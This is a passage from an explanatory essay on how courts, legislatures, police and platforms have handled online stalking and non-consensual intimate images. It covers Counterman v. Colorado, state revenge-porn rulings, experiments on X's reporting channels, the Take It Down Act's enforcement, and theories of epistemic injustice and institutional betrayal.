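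How badly the victim had suffered did not decide either the T-shirt case or Herrick's, so both rulings pass the test of principle. Scholars disagree about whether the courts chose the right principle. The legal scholar Goldman (2019), in *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit*, agreed with the appeals court completely. Citron (2023), in *The Continued (In)visibility of Cyber Gender Abuse*, argues that judges could have confined the immunity to libel and similar claims, and cites a few recent decisions that depart from the broad reading. She wants Congress to protect only platforms that take reasonable steps against stalking and intimate-image abuse. Congress has since passed the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images on request. Lawsuits over chatbots also raise the question of who "provides" a reply that a company's own model writes.

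### Counterman and the law of threats

Section 230 never protected the person who sends the abuse. Over two years, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to Coles Whalen, a Denver singer who did not know him. She never replied and blocked him repeatedly, but each time he opened a new account. He wrote of "a couple physical sightings" and of seeing her drive a white Jeep, a car she had once owned. In other messages he told her to die. Whalen had panic attacks and stopped performing. Counterman had a diagnosed mental illness and believed that they were having a conversation, according to *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE. A jury convicted him of stalking, and he received a sentence of four and a half years.

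Prosecutors had dropped the charges that involved threats. The jury convicted Counterman under a provision against repeated contact that causes serious emotional distress and would cause it in a reasonable person. On appeal, he argued that his messages were protected speech unless they were "true threats", the legal term for serious expressions of an intent to commit violence. The Colorado appeals court accepted this framing and ruled that the messages were true threats. The US Supreme Court also accepted it, and so decided a stalking case as if it were about threats.

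In June 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a Colorado man's stalking conviction by seven votes to two. Howe's *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* explains that the Court held the state courts had applied the wrong test by asking only how a reasonable person would take the messages. Prosecutors must also show that the sender was at least reckless. LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law* (2024) describes a reckless sender as one who is aware that others could regard his words as threatening violence and sends them anyway.

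Suppose two men each write to a woman, "I know when you leave work." One has read her reply that his messages terrify her, while the other sincerely believes that she is engaged to him. The words are equally frightening, but prosecutors would find it much easier to convict the first man. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, accepted that some threatening speech would go unpunished as a result. She reasoned that people would otherwise hold back lawful speech for fear that a court might misread it.

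The oral argument in April 2023 had a different tone. Chief Justice John Roberts read out a message that began "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you", and people laughed when he remarked, "I can't promise I haven't said that." Colorado's attorney general replied that the message was one of a great many unwanted ones. Roberts then picked out a picture of a liquor bottle with a joking caption and asked the attorney general to say it "in a threatening way". Justice Neil Gorsuch worried about convicting people "willy-nilly" in a world that was "increasingly sensitive".

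Citron calls this callous, and points out that a month earlier the Court had asked Congress for millions of dollars to protect the justices, citing threats against them. Roberts judged the messages one at a time, as did the officers who closed Helen's four complaints, and he kept doing so even after the attorney general explained why that was a mistake. Judges do use oral argument to try out awkward examples, and a state that wants to punish words should be able to explain what is wrong with them, but the remarks still trivialize the harm. The written decision does not repeat them, and its reasoning would apply to any threat, however serious.

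Citron has a better objection to the decision itself, which is that the majority weighed the speech that cautious senders might suppress but not the speech that victims give up, such as the concerts Whalen cancelled. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who agreed with the result, noted that the case was about stalking and that punishing repeated unwanted contact endangers free speech less than punishing a single remark. Someone is far less likely to send several hundred messages without meaning them than to blurt out one ugly sentence.

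Citron also predicted that police officers and prosecutors would use the ruling as another reason to turn victims away. She gives the example of the journalist Julia Ioffe, who felt after the decision that she had to tell her stalker in writing that he frightened her. He promised to stop, then resumed and said that she had been "confusing". The new standard could plausibly push victims into sending such messages, since they create evidence of what the stalker knew. One case and a prediction made within months of the ruling cannot show how often this happens.

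### When a law on intimate images goes too far

Defenders of broad speech protection can point to real cases. The American Civil Liberties Union told the Supreme Court about someone who was jailed for a single Facebook comment calling for a house to be burned down, posted after a local activist described being choked by a sheriff's deputy. The comment may have been a threat or an angry exaggeration about a matter of public concern. Vague laws let officials decide which, and they are likely to treat people they dislike most harshly. New York's old harassment law was also vague, and widening it in response to Barber's case would have made that problem worse.

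Early bills on non-consensual intimate imagery faced a similar objection, that they were overbroad, meaning they would punish a good deal of protected speech along with the harm they were meant to prevent. For example, a simple ban on publishing nude pictures without consent would have made it a crime for editors to print the photographs of naked prisoners at Abu Ghraib. In April 2018 a Texas appeals court struck down the state's law, partly because it applied regardless of the sharer's intent, but the state's highest criminal court later reversed the decision.

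Citron replies that the First Amendment has never protected all speech equally. It does not protect threats or extortion, and it protects disclosures of purely private matters less than political argument. She argues that nude pictures of a private person contribute nothing to public debate, so a law limited to them does little harm to free speech. This is persuasive in the case of a dentist whose former husband posts such pictures of her, but it does not justify a statute whose wording also covers the newspaper editor.

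Vermont's law was narrower. The case that tested it began when a woman sent nude photographs of herself to Anthony Coon through Facebook. Rebekah VanBuren, who described herself as Coon's girlfriend, posted them on his Facebook page and tagged the woman. When the woman phoned Coon to ask him to take them down, VanBuren called back, insulted her and said she would ruin her, according to VanHofwegen, in *State v. VanBuren*. The trial judge struck down the law. He applied strict scrutiny, which requires a restriction on speech to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn, and thought civil penalties might protect privacy while restricting speech less.

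In August 2018 the Vermont Supreme Court disagreed. The majority declined to create a new category of unprotected speech for "revenge porn", Courthouse News reported, but held that the law survived strict scrutiny. The law applied only to someone who meant to harm, harass, threaten or coerce the person shown. In the final opinion, *State v. VanBuren* (2019), the court also read the law to require that the defendant knew she was disclosing the images and knew that the person shown had not consented. The law would therefore pose little risk to an editor publishing a news story or to someone who honestly believed he had permission.

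The woman still lost, because the law excluded images in which the person had no reasonable expectation of privacy. Prosecutors had conceded that she and Coon were not in a relationship when she sent the images, and in June 2019 the Vermont Supreme Court found no evidence on which a jury could decide that she had such an expectation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermont Supreme Court Reads Revenge Porn Law Narrowly* summarizes the result as a rule about photographs sent to someone with whom the sender has no current romantic relationship. A court can therefore endorse a new law in full and still leave the first complainant without a remedy because her case lacks one element.

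Justice Marilyn Skogland dissented from the decision to uphold the law, writing that the state could not reasonably take on the job of protecting people "from their own folly" at the expense of free speech. Principle and trivialization are hardest to separate here, because whether the state has a compelling interest is a proper legal question, but Skogland answered it partly by blaming the victim. A judge who saw the woman as betrayed rather than foolish might have answered differently.

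The Illinois case, *People v. Austin*, had a more sympathetic defendant. According to JOLT Digest's *People v. Austin*, Bethany Austin's fiancé was having an affair with a neighbour, and their messages, including nude photographs, appeared on Austin's iPad because she and her fiancé shared an iCloud account. After the engagement ended, she showed the pictures to a few relatives and friends. Her *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* says she did so to rebut her fiancé's false account of the break-up. Prosecutors charged her with a felony.

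A trial judge threw out the charge as a violation of free speech, but *People v. Austin* (Neville, 2019) reinstated it by a vote of five to two. The opinion cited the Vermont decision with approval and reasoned that constitutional protection is "less rigorous" for purely private matters, as First Amendment Watch reported. The Illinois law was harsher than Vermont's because it did not require intent to harm and, according to the state's *Brief in Opposition* (Raoul, Notz et al.), covered not only people who knew the images were meant to stay private but also those who should have known.

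Chicago Daily Law Bulletin's *Illinois revenge porn law survives high court challenge* (2019) reports Neville's view that requiring intent to cause distress would defeat the law's purpose. Survey evidence gives this view some support. In a 2017 national survey that Citron cites, 159 of 3,044 adults admitted sharing someone's sexual images without permission. Of those, 79% said they wanted to share the images with friends, and only 11% said they did it because they were upset with the person. People may play down their own malice, but if the answers are roughly honest, a law aimed at revenge would miss most offenders. English police turned away victims because the motive did not look like revenge.

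The dissenters in Illinois, like the Vermont trial judge, preferred to let victims sue, which would spare offenders prison. But a lawsuit is expensive, and the former boyfriend often has no money. The platform has money, but Section 230 protects it, so lawyers have little reason to take the case. Section 230 therefore makes it harder for victims to use the remedy these judges preferred.

### From one state to forty-eight

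The number of states with a law against disclosing nude images without consent grew from one to 25 in the decade to 2015. It reached 39 in October 2019, according to the Chicago Daily Law Bulletin, and Citron reported 48 states, plus the District of Columbia and Guam, in November 2023. Most states therefore acted within about a decade, which is fast for criminal law.

Part of the explanation is that victims began to speak under their own names. Holly Jacobs was a doctoral student when she found nude photographs of herself on more than 300 websites, some with her contact details and a claim that she wanted sex. Someone emailed the photographs to her employer. Federal agents told her they could do nothing because the attacks did not affect national security. Florida police called the abuse a civil matter, even though the state already had a law against cyber harassment. Their answer was apparently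 wrong in law, although it sounded like legal principle. Officers who took the harm seriously would have had a reason to check.

Jacobs went public and helped found the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign group. Its legislative director, the law professor Mary Anne Franks, helped states draft their laws and wrote a model statute. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, a law review article, evaluates three states' laws against that model. A model statute matters because few state legislators know much about the First Amendment. Jacobs's story could persuade them that something was wrong, but they still needed wording that would punish the former boyfriend without also punishing the newspaper.

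Citron credits the group with much of the unusually quick change. As a co-founder, she is well placed to judge its influence but also has a reason to rate it highly. Nobody seems to have compared states where the group lobbied hard with states where it did not. The spread of camera phones in those years may also have contributed, since more legislators must have heard the same complaint from constituents.

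Some prosecutors used existing laws against new online harms, which was possible when the offender did something those laws already forbade. Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, brought extortion and identity theft charges against the operators of websites that solicited nude photographs and demanded large fees to remove them. One operator, Kevin Bollaert, was convicted. The demand for money was the element missing from Barber's case.

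According to Citron, about half the states had well-designed laws on online stalking and harassment in 2015. Laws in the other states still covered only abuse sent directly to the victim, the same gap that had let Barber escape punishment. In 2023, she reported that police and prosecutors rarely use good laws where they exist.

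## How platforms handle reports of intimate images

Victims usually have to ask the website to remove an intimate image, even after the man who posted it has been convicted, and some victims ask no one else. *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 13 adults in the United States who had been through this. The abuse dated from 2011 to 2024, and five of the participants were under 18 when it happened. The researchers recruited some participants through a victims' organization and deliberately sought people who had dealt with several sites, so the interviews are good evidence of how a report can go wrong but not of how often it does.

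### From the form to the reply

Every site puts its reporting form in a different place. When the news site Indicator checked 16 apps and websites in May 2026, Bluesky listed faked nudes under "Adult content" and seemed to accept reports only from people with an account. Ads for paid services can also push the official forms down the search results. Some paid help may be worthless. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the US consumer protection agency, sued a company that it accused of misleading victims of sexual blackmail into believing it would identify the criminals and stop the attacks. A federal court temporarily halted the company's activities.

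After finding the form, the victim has to choose a category. One person Li and colleagues interviewed discovered that someone had stolen their erotic photographs, opened an Instagram account in their name and built a website to solicit sex from their followers. This was impersonation, harassment and a breach of the rules on sexual content, but the form accepted only one category. The participant searched online for the category most likely to get a response, asked ten or fifteen friends to report the account too, and reported it daily until it came down.

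An account impersonating another participant showed pictures of her in leggings to an audience of Muslims and people of her own nationality. She found this shameful, though the same pictures would not have been shameful to her elsewhere. The pictures contained no nudity, so a moderator who looks only at them will see nothing wrong, much as each police officer saw nothing wrong with one of Helen's messages.

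People who report intimate images usually have to look at the pictures again to supply evidence. One participant, whose photographs had come from a breach of Snapchat, no longer had copies. To report the pictures to Google, they had to find them on the site that had published them, take screenshots and submit those. The site kept putting the pictures back, so the participant filled in Google's form four to six times, roughly every two or three days. They also worried that someone would hack Google and steal the screenshots.

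Victims who try to protect themselves can lose the ability to report. A young woman whose harasser threatened to share her nude photographs could not report him on Reddit after she had blocked and unblocked him there. On Discord, deleting messages that were painful to reread also deleted the evidence. Police often tell victims to block the sender, apparently without knowing that blocking can prevent a report.

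The person reporting an image sees little of what the platform does next. Large platforms use both software and human moderators, and she usually can't tell which handled her complaint. In *Mapping the Burden*, Harlan, Jo and Crockett examined the reporting forms of seven large services in 2026 and found that most keep reported images visible until they reach a decision. One woman in the interview study waited two weeks for Tumblr to act, and by then people had downloaded her picture and posted it elsewhere.

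Participants most often complained that they got no reply or got one too late to matter. Others received an automated message, with nobody to question and no way to appeal. Instagram told one woman that accounts using her nude photograph and sending her insults did not break its rules. It may have examined her report and wrongly rejected it, or it may have dismissed the report without examining it. Victims cannot tell which happened when a site gives no reasons.

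Reporting can also get the victim into trouble. A participant told Discord moderators about a man who had offered to pay her for sexual images while she was a minor. They banned her for "unsafe activity" and "teen self-endangerment", and she could not use the service for several days. The rule was presumably meant to protect children, but when she later reported abuse to Reddit, she left things out for fear of another ban.

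Three of the 13 participants were able to stop reporting within about twelve hours, all in cases from 2018 or earlier. Most of the others had to keep reporting for months or years, and two were still reporting when the researchers spoke to them.

### Fifty photographs on X

Interviews cannot show what a site would have done with the same photograph if the victim had reported it differently. An experiment with the same lead author, Li Qiwei of the University of Michigan, comes closer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to make nude pictures of five fictional women, and used facial-recognition and image-search tools to check that the faces matched no real person. They posted each picture once from each of ten new accounts on X, formerly Twitter, for a total of fifty posts.

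The researchers waited at least ten days to give X a chance to act unprompted. Then they reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules forbid. A week later they reported the other 25 as copyright infringement under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the 1998 law that requires websites to remove pirated material when its owner complains. Each report came from an account in the name of the woman in the picture.

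| | Copyright reports | Non-consensual nudity reports |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed within 21 days | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | None removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |
| Details that only this form required | Street address, link to the original, legal acknowledgement | Official identification |

The slowest copyright removal took about 25 hours. X did not respond to any of the nudity reports, although its policy was to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who first posted such an image.

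The two groups of posts contained the same five pictures, on the same site, from nearly identical accounts. Posts in both groups got few views, eight on average, so popularity cannot explain the result. The remaining explanation is how the researchers reported the pictures. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," Li told Hindi (2026) in the university article *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* The article gave October 2026 as the study's publication date.

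Legal force is the most likely explanation, but the copyright and nudity reports also differed in other ways. The copyright reports included a longer message because X had rejected a short one in a trial run and asked for more information. The copyright form also asked for different details, and different staff may have read the reports. The nudity form required official identification, which the women did not have because they were invented. If the nudity reports stalled because X could not verify the women's identities, a real victim with a passport might have had more success, though X never told the reporters that anything was missing.

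The effective sample is also smaller than the number of pictures. X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of each woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals were probably closer to five decisions. Even with only five decisions in each group, a five-to-nothing split would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times.

The experiment covered one platform, X, over a few weeks, with pictures of young white women. The posts came from accounts that were a week or two old and carried tags such as "porn", which may have made them look like ordinary adult advertising. X might have responded faster to a picture that thousands of people were sharing. The result is strong evidence that X's nudity channel could fail completely, but it doesn't show how often other sites fail.

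### Copyright complaints outside X

Copyright law is an awkward remedy for this harm. The person who took a photograph normally owns the copyright, and that person may be the abuser. A site may also pass the complainant's name and address to the person who posted the picture. A woman whose face appears in an AI-made nude probably owns no copyright in it.

Copyright complaints also work much less well on the rest of the web. In *A Law of One's Own*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) followed 1,564 copyright complaints about intimate images from Lumen, a Harvard archive that collects removal requests from companies such as Google. The complaints covered 70,502 web addresses, and the researchers checked every day whether each page was still up. Only 4% of the pages disappeared within 48 hours of the complaint. They estimated that more than half were still up after 60 days.

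All but 50 of these complaints concerned commercial material, such as videos stolen from performers who sell them by subscription, so the figures are weaker evidence about private photographs. Many of the complaints also went to Google, asking it to drop a page from its search results. The researchers had no record of whether the website itself had received a complaint, so victims may never have contacted some of the sites in the slow majority. The researchers argue that people usually write to the website before they try Google, in which case the true delays were longer than those measured.

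Google was faster, at least with private images. It dropped 58% of the pages containing them from its search results within three days, compared with 31% of the commercial pages within a week. Delisting makes a picture harder to find by searching for someone's name, but anyone with the link can still see it.

The researchers also identified the 13 sites that appeared most often in complaints about private images. Nearly all were small for pornography sites, though each drew at least 1.6 million visits a month. Ten had a form for copyright complaints. X, a large American company with lawyers and assets, has good reason to obey a federal law. The operator of a small site whose whole business is stolen nudes has much less to lose by ignoring it, especially from outside the United States.

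### What a moderator cannot see

Platforms struggle with reports of intimate images partly because of the volume of complaints they receive. By January 2024, Google was receiving an estimated 30 million copyright removal requests a week, and X received more than 150,000 copyright notices in 2021. Those figures cover films, music and everything else, but the companies have to find the reports about intimate images among all their other complaints.

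Consent is harder to establish. An image of child sexual abuse is illegal whoever posts it, so a site that has identified one can block every copy. A nude picture of an adult may be legitimate, and X's rules permit nudity if the people shown have agreed to it. A complaint about a picture of a naked woman may come from the woman herself, from a rival who wants to damage a performer's business, or from someone who dislikes nudity, and the moderator can't tell which from the picture. Asking for identification would help, but a woman who has just lost control of her photographs would then have to send her passport to a stranger.

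Platforms can remove images quickly if they don't verify the requests. In the Michigan experiment, X removed 25 pictures after receiving requests in the names of five fictitious women, with addresses the researchers had picked at random. These removals harmed nobody, but a false request could remove a real account holder's lawful pictures in the same way.

### What the Take It Down Act requires

The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. It made publishing intimate images without consent a federal crime and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. Section 230 had let platforms ignore removal requests.

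The Take It Down Act's duty to remove images applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' material, and to those that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* lists social media, messaging, image-sharing and gaming services among those covered. The Act excludes services that consist mainly of material the operator has selected. Harlan and colleagues add that it is unclear how far the Act applies to companies that supply AI tools for making non-consensual intimate images but do not see themselves as hosts.

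A victim, or someone she authorizes, starts the process by sending a valid request. Playboy's form, *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, for example, asks for a signature, enough information to find the picture, a brief good-faith statement that she did not consent to its publication, and her contact details. The Take It Down Act covers faked images as well as real ones and does not require her to have taken the photograph, so it helps many people whom copyright law leaves out.

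The site then has 48 hours to remove the picture. A request filed at nine on a Friday evening is due by nine on Sunday evening, so a site that reviews requests by hand needs people working at weekends. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that attention to online posts peaks within about 30 hours, so even a site that meets the deadline may act after most of the damage is done.

The site must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies that it knows of. When the Michigan researchers tested X, reporting one copy of a picture had no effect on another copy on the same account. Many large companies find copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from each reported image and comparing it with the codes of other uploads. People can often avoid a match by editing the picture. The Act does not define "reasonable efforts", as Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images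 Online* (2026) points out. A copy on a different site needs a new request.

The FTC enforces the Take It Down Act. Its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $53,088 per violation and suggests that sites number each request so that victims can track it. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the agency also expects sites to accept requests from people without accounts.

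A victim who gets no answer within 48 hours can complain on a government website, and the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how. The agency describes these complaints as a way to keep platforms accountable. They are useful, but they don't give the victim a right of appeal to get a particular photograph removed.

### The record since May 2026

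By the deadline of 19 May, 15 of the 16 services Indicator checked had some way to report faked intimate images. The exception was Apple, whose App Store had no dedicated form. X had added a menu option that named the Act. Meta told Indicator that it had already been complying for several months.

The easiest part of the law to check is whether a platform has a reporting form, but having one doesn't mean the platform acts on reports. X had a form in 2024, when it ignored all 25 nudity reports in the Michigan experiment. Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment since the deadline, and the Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or how quickly they respond. Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* warns that the Act's vague wording lets companies do only the minimum needed to stay out of trouble.

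The FTC began by writing to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, TikTok and X, in the week before the deadline to remind them of their duties. The day after the deadline, the FTC (2026) warned 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to remove the clothes from photographs of people. It said they appeared to be breaking the law by giving victims no way to request removal. The FTC added that the warning letters were not a formal finding.

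Federal prosecutors have also used the part of the Act that makes publication a crime. By mid-June, the U.S. Attorney's office in Brooklyn had announced two arrests. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the Justice Department seized internet domains used to publish forged sexual images. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, describes these as the first domain seizures under the Act.

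Seizing a domain can work against an operator who would have ignored a fine, so it is more useful than a removal form against the worst small sites. But the arrests and seizures do not show whether ordinary platforms respond to victims' reports in time. By early December the FTC had apparently not announced a case against any platform for missing the 48-hour limit.

### False and abusive complaints

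Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the Act encourages platforms to "shoot first, ask questions never". They face a large fine if they wrongly leave a picture up, but the Act protects them if they remove a lawful one in good faith. Suppose a moderator thinks a complaint has only a one-in-twenty chance of being valid. If the FTC punished every violation in full, ignoring the complaint would carry an expected fine of about $2,650, while removing the picture would cost almost nothing. The judge in the AOL case had feared much the same incentive.

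The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the victims' group that helped states write their laws on intimate images, shares part of this worry. Harlan and colleagues, one of whom has consulted for the group, report its view that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints and may leave people without recourse when their lawful posts are removed. The objection carries more weight because the group has spent years trying to get such images removed.

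Pfefferkorn is particularly concerned about sex workers, trans people and political speech. Something similar happened when Tumblr removed all nude content after Congress passed laws in 2018 that made websites liable for facilitating sex trafficking. The ban removed pictures that one woman in the interview study had been trying for years to get off the site, but it also removed pictures that other people had chosen to post. Li and colleagues call this a collective punishment that hurt victims too, because several participants, including this woman, found that sharing sexual images by choice helped them recover.

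Supporters of the Act can reply that it covers only intimate images, so a moderator can quickly reject a complaint about a newspaper article or a bad restaurant review. The person complaining also has to sign a statement and give contact details. These are fair points, but a signature is weak protection against someone willing to lie, and neither safeguard helps with a complaint about a performer's own pictures or a crude satirical image of a politician. The best argument for the law is probably that X removed none of the 25 pictures when only its own policy required it to act.

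After six months, public enforcement has targeted nudify tools and forged nudes, not the speech that critics want to protect, which is mildly reassuring. But wrongful removals would be hard to spot, because platforms do not have to report them and many of the people affected would have reasons not to complain in public.

Critics also worry about who will enforce the law and against whom. Donald Trump told Congress in 2025, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too", and complained that nobody got treated worse online than he did. Pfefferkorn expects companies close to his administration, particularly X, to face few consequences. Uneven enforcement could therefore lead some platforms to remove too much for fear of penalties, while others that expect none do too little to help victims.

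Li and colleagues suggest hiding a reported picture until someone has reviewed it. This would address victims' complaint that sites leave pictures up while they decide, and give moderators time to check doubtful reports. But it would also let anyone hide a lawful picture for a day or two by filing a false report. A sex worker could lose two days' income, or more if the same person kept filing reports, so platforms would need to restrict people who repeatedly filed false ones. They would also need to tell whoever posted the picture why it was hidden and let them respond, without revealing the victim's name or address.

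## Explanations for the repeated dismissal

Police officers, judges and moderators often gave victims the same answer, but not always for the same reason. For example, a desk officer might send home a woman who tells him that her former husband has put nude photographs of her on a website. The officer may have no name for what the husband did. He may think she is exaggerating, or believe her but think that pictures on a screen do little damage. He may find no offence that fits. His superintendent may care mainly about burglary figures, or the officer may not know how to find out who runs a website. A course on tracing websites would help only in the last case.

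### No word for it

In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job in a physics department at Cornell University after repeated unwanted sexual advances. When a claims investigator asked why she had left after eight years, she did not know how to describe the advances, according to an account quoted by BroadAgenda, a University of Canberra website. A group of women then decided to hold a public meeting about such behaviour, and when they needed a name for it to advertise the meeting, someone suggested "sexual harassment".

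Wood's story is the standard example of what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* describes this as an unfair disadvantage in understanding one's own experience, caused by a gap in the ideas a society shares for interpreting it. *Powerlessness and Social Interpretation* (Fricker, 2006) traces such gaps to unequal power. Few judges, editors or professors in 1970 were women, so most of the people who decided what counted as a problem at work had never faced Wood's.

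Fricker's idea is harder to apply to a new technology, because at first nobody has a word for the harm. The first person stalked by email was arguably just unlucky. The lack of a word becomes an injustice in her sense if it persists because the people affected have little say in how others describe their lives.

A missing word matters most at the stage Felstiner and colleagues call naming, when a person first recognizes an injury. They add that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, and less likely to complain if they do. Citron interviewed a woman who blamed herself after a hotel employee posted videos of her showering in her room to pornography sites, even though she had words for what he had done.

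Felstiner and colleagues also describe a Chicago television programme about a woman who sued and won damages after police strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. They presumably knew what had happened to them, but learned from the programme that someone could complain about it and win.

Some philosophers think Fricker puts too much weight on missing concepts. In *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice*, Goetze (2018) discusses groups that have developed their own ways of describing an experience, which the rest of society does not share. In *Hermeneutical Injustice and the Problem of Authority*, Romdenh-Romluc argues that the real conflict is between competing views of the world. On either account, a victim may describe the harm clearly to an officer who would describe it differently, for example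 as "a bad break-up".

If institutions dismissed new harms mainly because there were no words for them, victims would struggle to say what was wrong, and officials would file the same kind of complaint under several headings. Both problems would ease soon after a name caught on.

### Whether anyone believes her

Fricker's other kind of injustice concerns people who can describe a harm but are not believed. In the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*, Marge Sherwood suspects, correctly, that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father tells her, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses the scene to introduce cases in which a hearer, because of prejudice, gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves.

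Prejudice is essential to the definition. Fricker imagines a philosopher who discounts an ethicist's views on ethics because a university web page led her to mistake him for a medical doctor. She has misjudged him but done him no injustice of this kind, even if she searched carelessly. Similarly, an officer who misreads the date on a screenshot and concludes that the victim is lying has made a bad mistake, but not necessarily a prejudiced one. Evidence of prejudice would be officials treating the same complaint differently depending on who brings it.

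*Law's Expressive Value in Combating Cyber Gender Harassment* (Citron, 2009) places online abuse in a longer history of trivializing harms to women. Until the 1970s, many employers regarded sexual harassment as harmless flirting. They told women who could not bear it to change supervisors or find another job, and commentators warned that lawsuits would spoil workplace camaraderie. Police declined to arrest violent husbands on the grounds that the home was sacred and an arrest might end the marriage, while judges and caseworkers held the wife responsible. Officials later told victims of online abuse to stay off the internet, much as employers had told harassed women to find another job.

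The comparison goes beyond credibility. An employer could believe a secretary's account of what her supervisor did and still discount her injury by calling it flirting. Fricker's definition fits this case less neatly, unless "this is ruining my life" counts as testimony that he has refused to believe.

Similar excuses do not prove a similar cause, since adults have also told many bullied boys to ignore the bullying. Citron cites survey evidence that women suffer more of this abuse. In 2020, 13% of women and 9% of men told the Pew Research Center that someone had stalked them online. This means women lose more when police neglect the abuse, but it does not show that police treat women's complaints worse than men's.

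### "Images could not hurt her"

Kara Jefts, an art historian, brought police screenshots of her former boyfriend's many posts, which showed her naked and falsely claimed she had a sexually transmitted disease. She also brought copies of messages he had sent to her mother and grandmother, and samples from thousands of emails threatening her with rape and death. According to Citron, officers told her that images could not hurt her and that she should ignore them. Jefts tried police in three New York counties and, after moving, in Illinois, but none helped.

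These officers apparently accepted her facts, but they seem to have believed that online harm is not quite real, or that the victim can end it by looking away. Jefts explained to them that she couldn't, because the posts appeared when anyone searched for her name and she had to explain them to employers, friends and dates.

Looking away does work against some online abuse. A man insulted by strangers during a video game can end the insults by leaving. Citron acknowledges that someone groped in virtual reality can remove the headset, and that no search engine will show the assault to her employer. Looking away fails when the abuser's audience is other people, as in Jefts's case, or when the messages warn of something he means to do in person. An officer who treats all online abuse like an insult in a game will therefore give some victims dangerous advice.

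A review of Citron's book *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, criticizes the book for never fully explaining why the law was so slow to respond. The reviewer suggests that criminal law developed to keep the king's peace, and that domestic violence and online abuse both seem to happen outside it. The husband ruled the home, while people imagined cyberspace as a wilderness with no ruler. This account would be hard to test, but it does explain why an official might think online abuse is outside his responsibility even when he can see that it hurts people.

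### Forms, incentives and skills

An official who has the right word for a harm, believes the victim and understands how badly she is hurt may still turn her away because her complaint doesn't fit his categories. Felstiner and colleagues describe an exercise for training mediators in which a wife hits her husband's lover with a rock. The police and the court deal with the assault, and nobody discusses the husband until the judge sends the two women to mediation. The police need to narrow the dispute because they can prove an assault but not a love triangle. But if the important part of a complaint lies outside the category, even careful officials will address the wrong problem.

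Website forms also narrow complaints. A character limit forced some of the people Li and colleagues interviewed to describe the abuse in about two sentences. Participants also believed that platforms took a report more seriously if it named one violation rather than several overlapping ones. When bad categories cause a dismissal, officials sometimes express sympathy as they turn the victim away, and they act on nearly identical conduct that includes an element they recognize.

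Incentives can also lead institutions to dismiss harms. Felstiner and colleagues cite research on lawyers who talked customers out of complaints against shops, partly because they did not want to offend businesses that might become clients. Such a lawyer may know the law and believe the customer, so better information would not change his behaviour. Police forces may encourage the kinds of complaint that bring prestige or justify a larger budget. Liability, costs and performance targets can also influence how institutions respond to complaints. The sign of such incentives is that an institution's response changes when the penalty or publicity does, although nobody has learned anything new about the harm.

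The last and simplest explanation is that officials lack the skill or the staff. Felstiner and colleagues note that police discourage disputes that require skills they lack. The Jotwell reviewer adds that anonymous abusers are hard to identify and that police, prosecutors and judges often lacked the technical knowledge to understand what the abuse could do. If a lack of skill or staff were the main problem, officers would handle online fraud as badly as online abuse, and trained teams would do much better with the same cases.

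### What dismissal does to the victim

Writers on online abuse also often cite the psychological theory of institutional betrayal, in which an institution harms someone who trusts or depends on it. Smith and Freyd's *Institutional Betrayal* includes failures to act, such as not interviewing a suspect for two weeks, as well as deliberate acts, such as punishing the person who complained. The theory covers people who depend on an institution without trusting it, such as a woman who expects nothing from the courts but needs one to grant her divorce.

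Smith and Freyd (2013), in *Dangerous Safe Havens*, measured institutional betrayal with a questionnaire given to 345 women at an American university. It listed seven things an institution might have done, such as making an unwanted sexual experience hard to report or covering it up. Smith and Freyd did not ask whether the women felt betrayed, because people who depend on an institution may be slow to see what it has done to them. Of the 233 women who had had an unwanted sexual experience, 46% reported at least one of the seven.

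The betrayal score did not predict psychological symptoms by itself. Smith and Freyd report that it strengthened the link between unwanted sexual experiences and four of the six kinds of symptom they measured, but in their results table the effect is statistically significant for only two, anxiety and a group of symptoms associated with sexual abuse. They measured everything at once, so women in greater distress may have been more likely to notice or remember an institution's failings.

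The study contains little about how institutions handle complaints. Only nine women said an institution had responded inadequately to a report, while 50 said it had made such experiences seem like no big deal. Researchers call the opposite behaviour institutional courage, which roughly means facing the problem honestly and supporting the person who raises it. In *Institutional Courage Attenuates the Association Between Institutional Betrayal and Trauma Symptoms*, a later study of campus assault survivors, Adams-Clark, Barnes and colleagues report that institutional courage weakens the link between betrayal and trauma symptoms.

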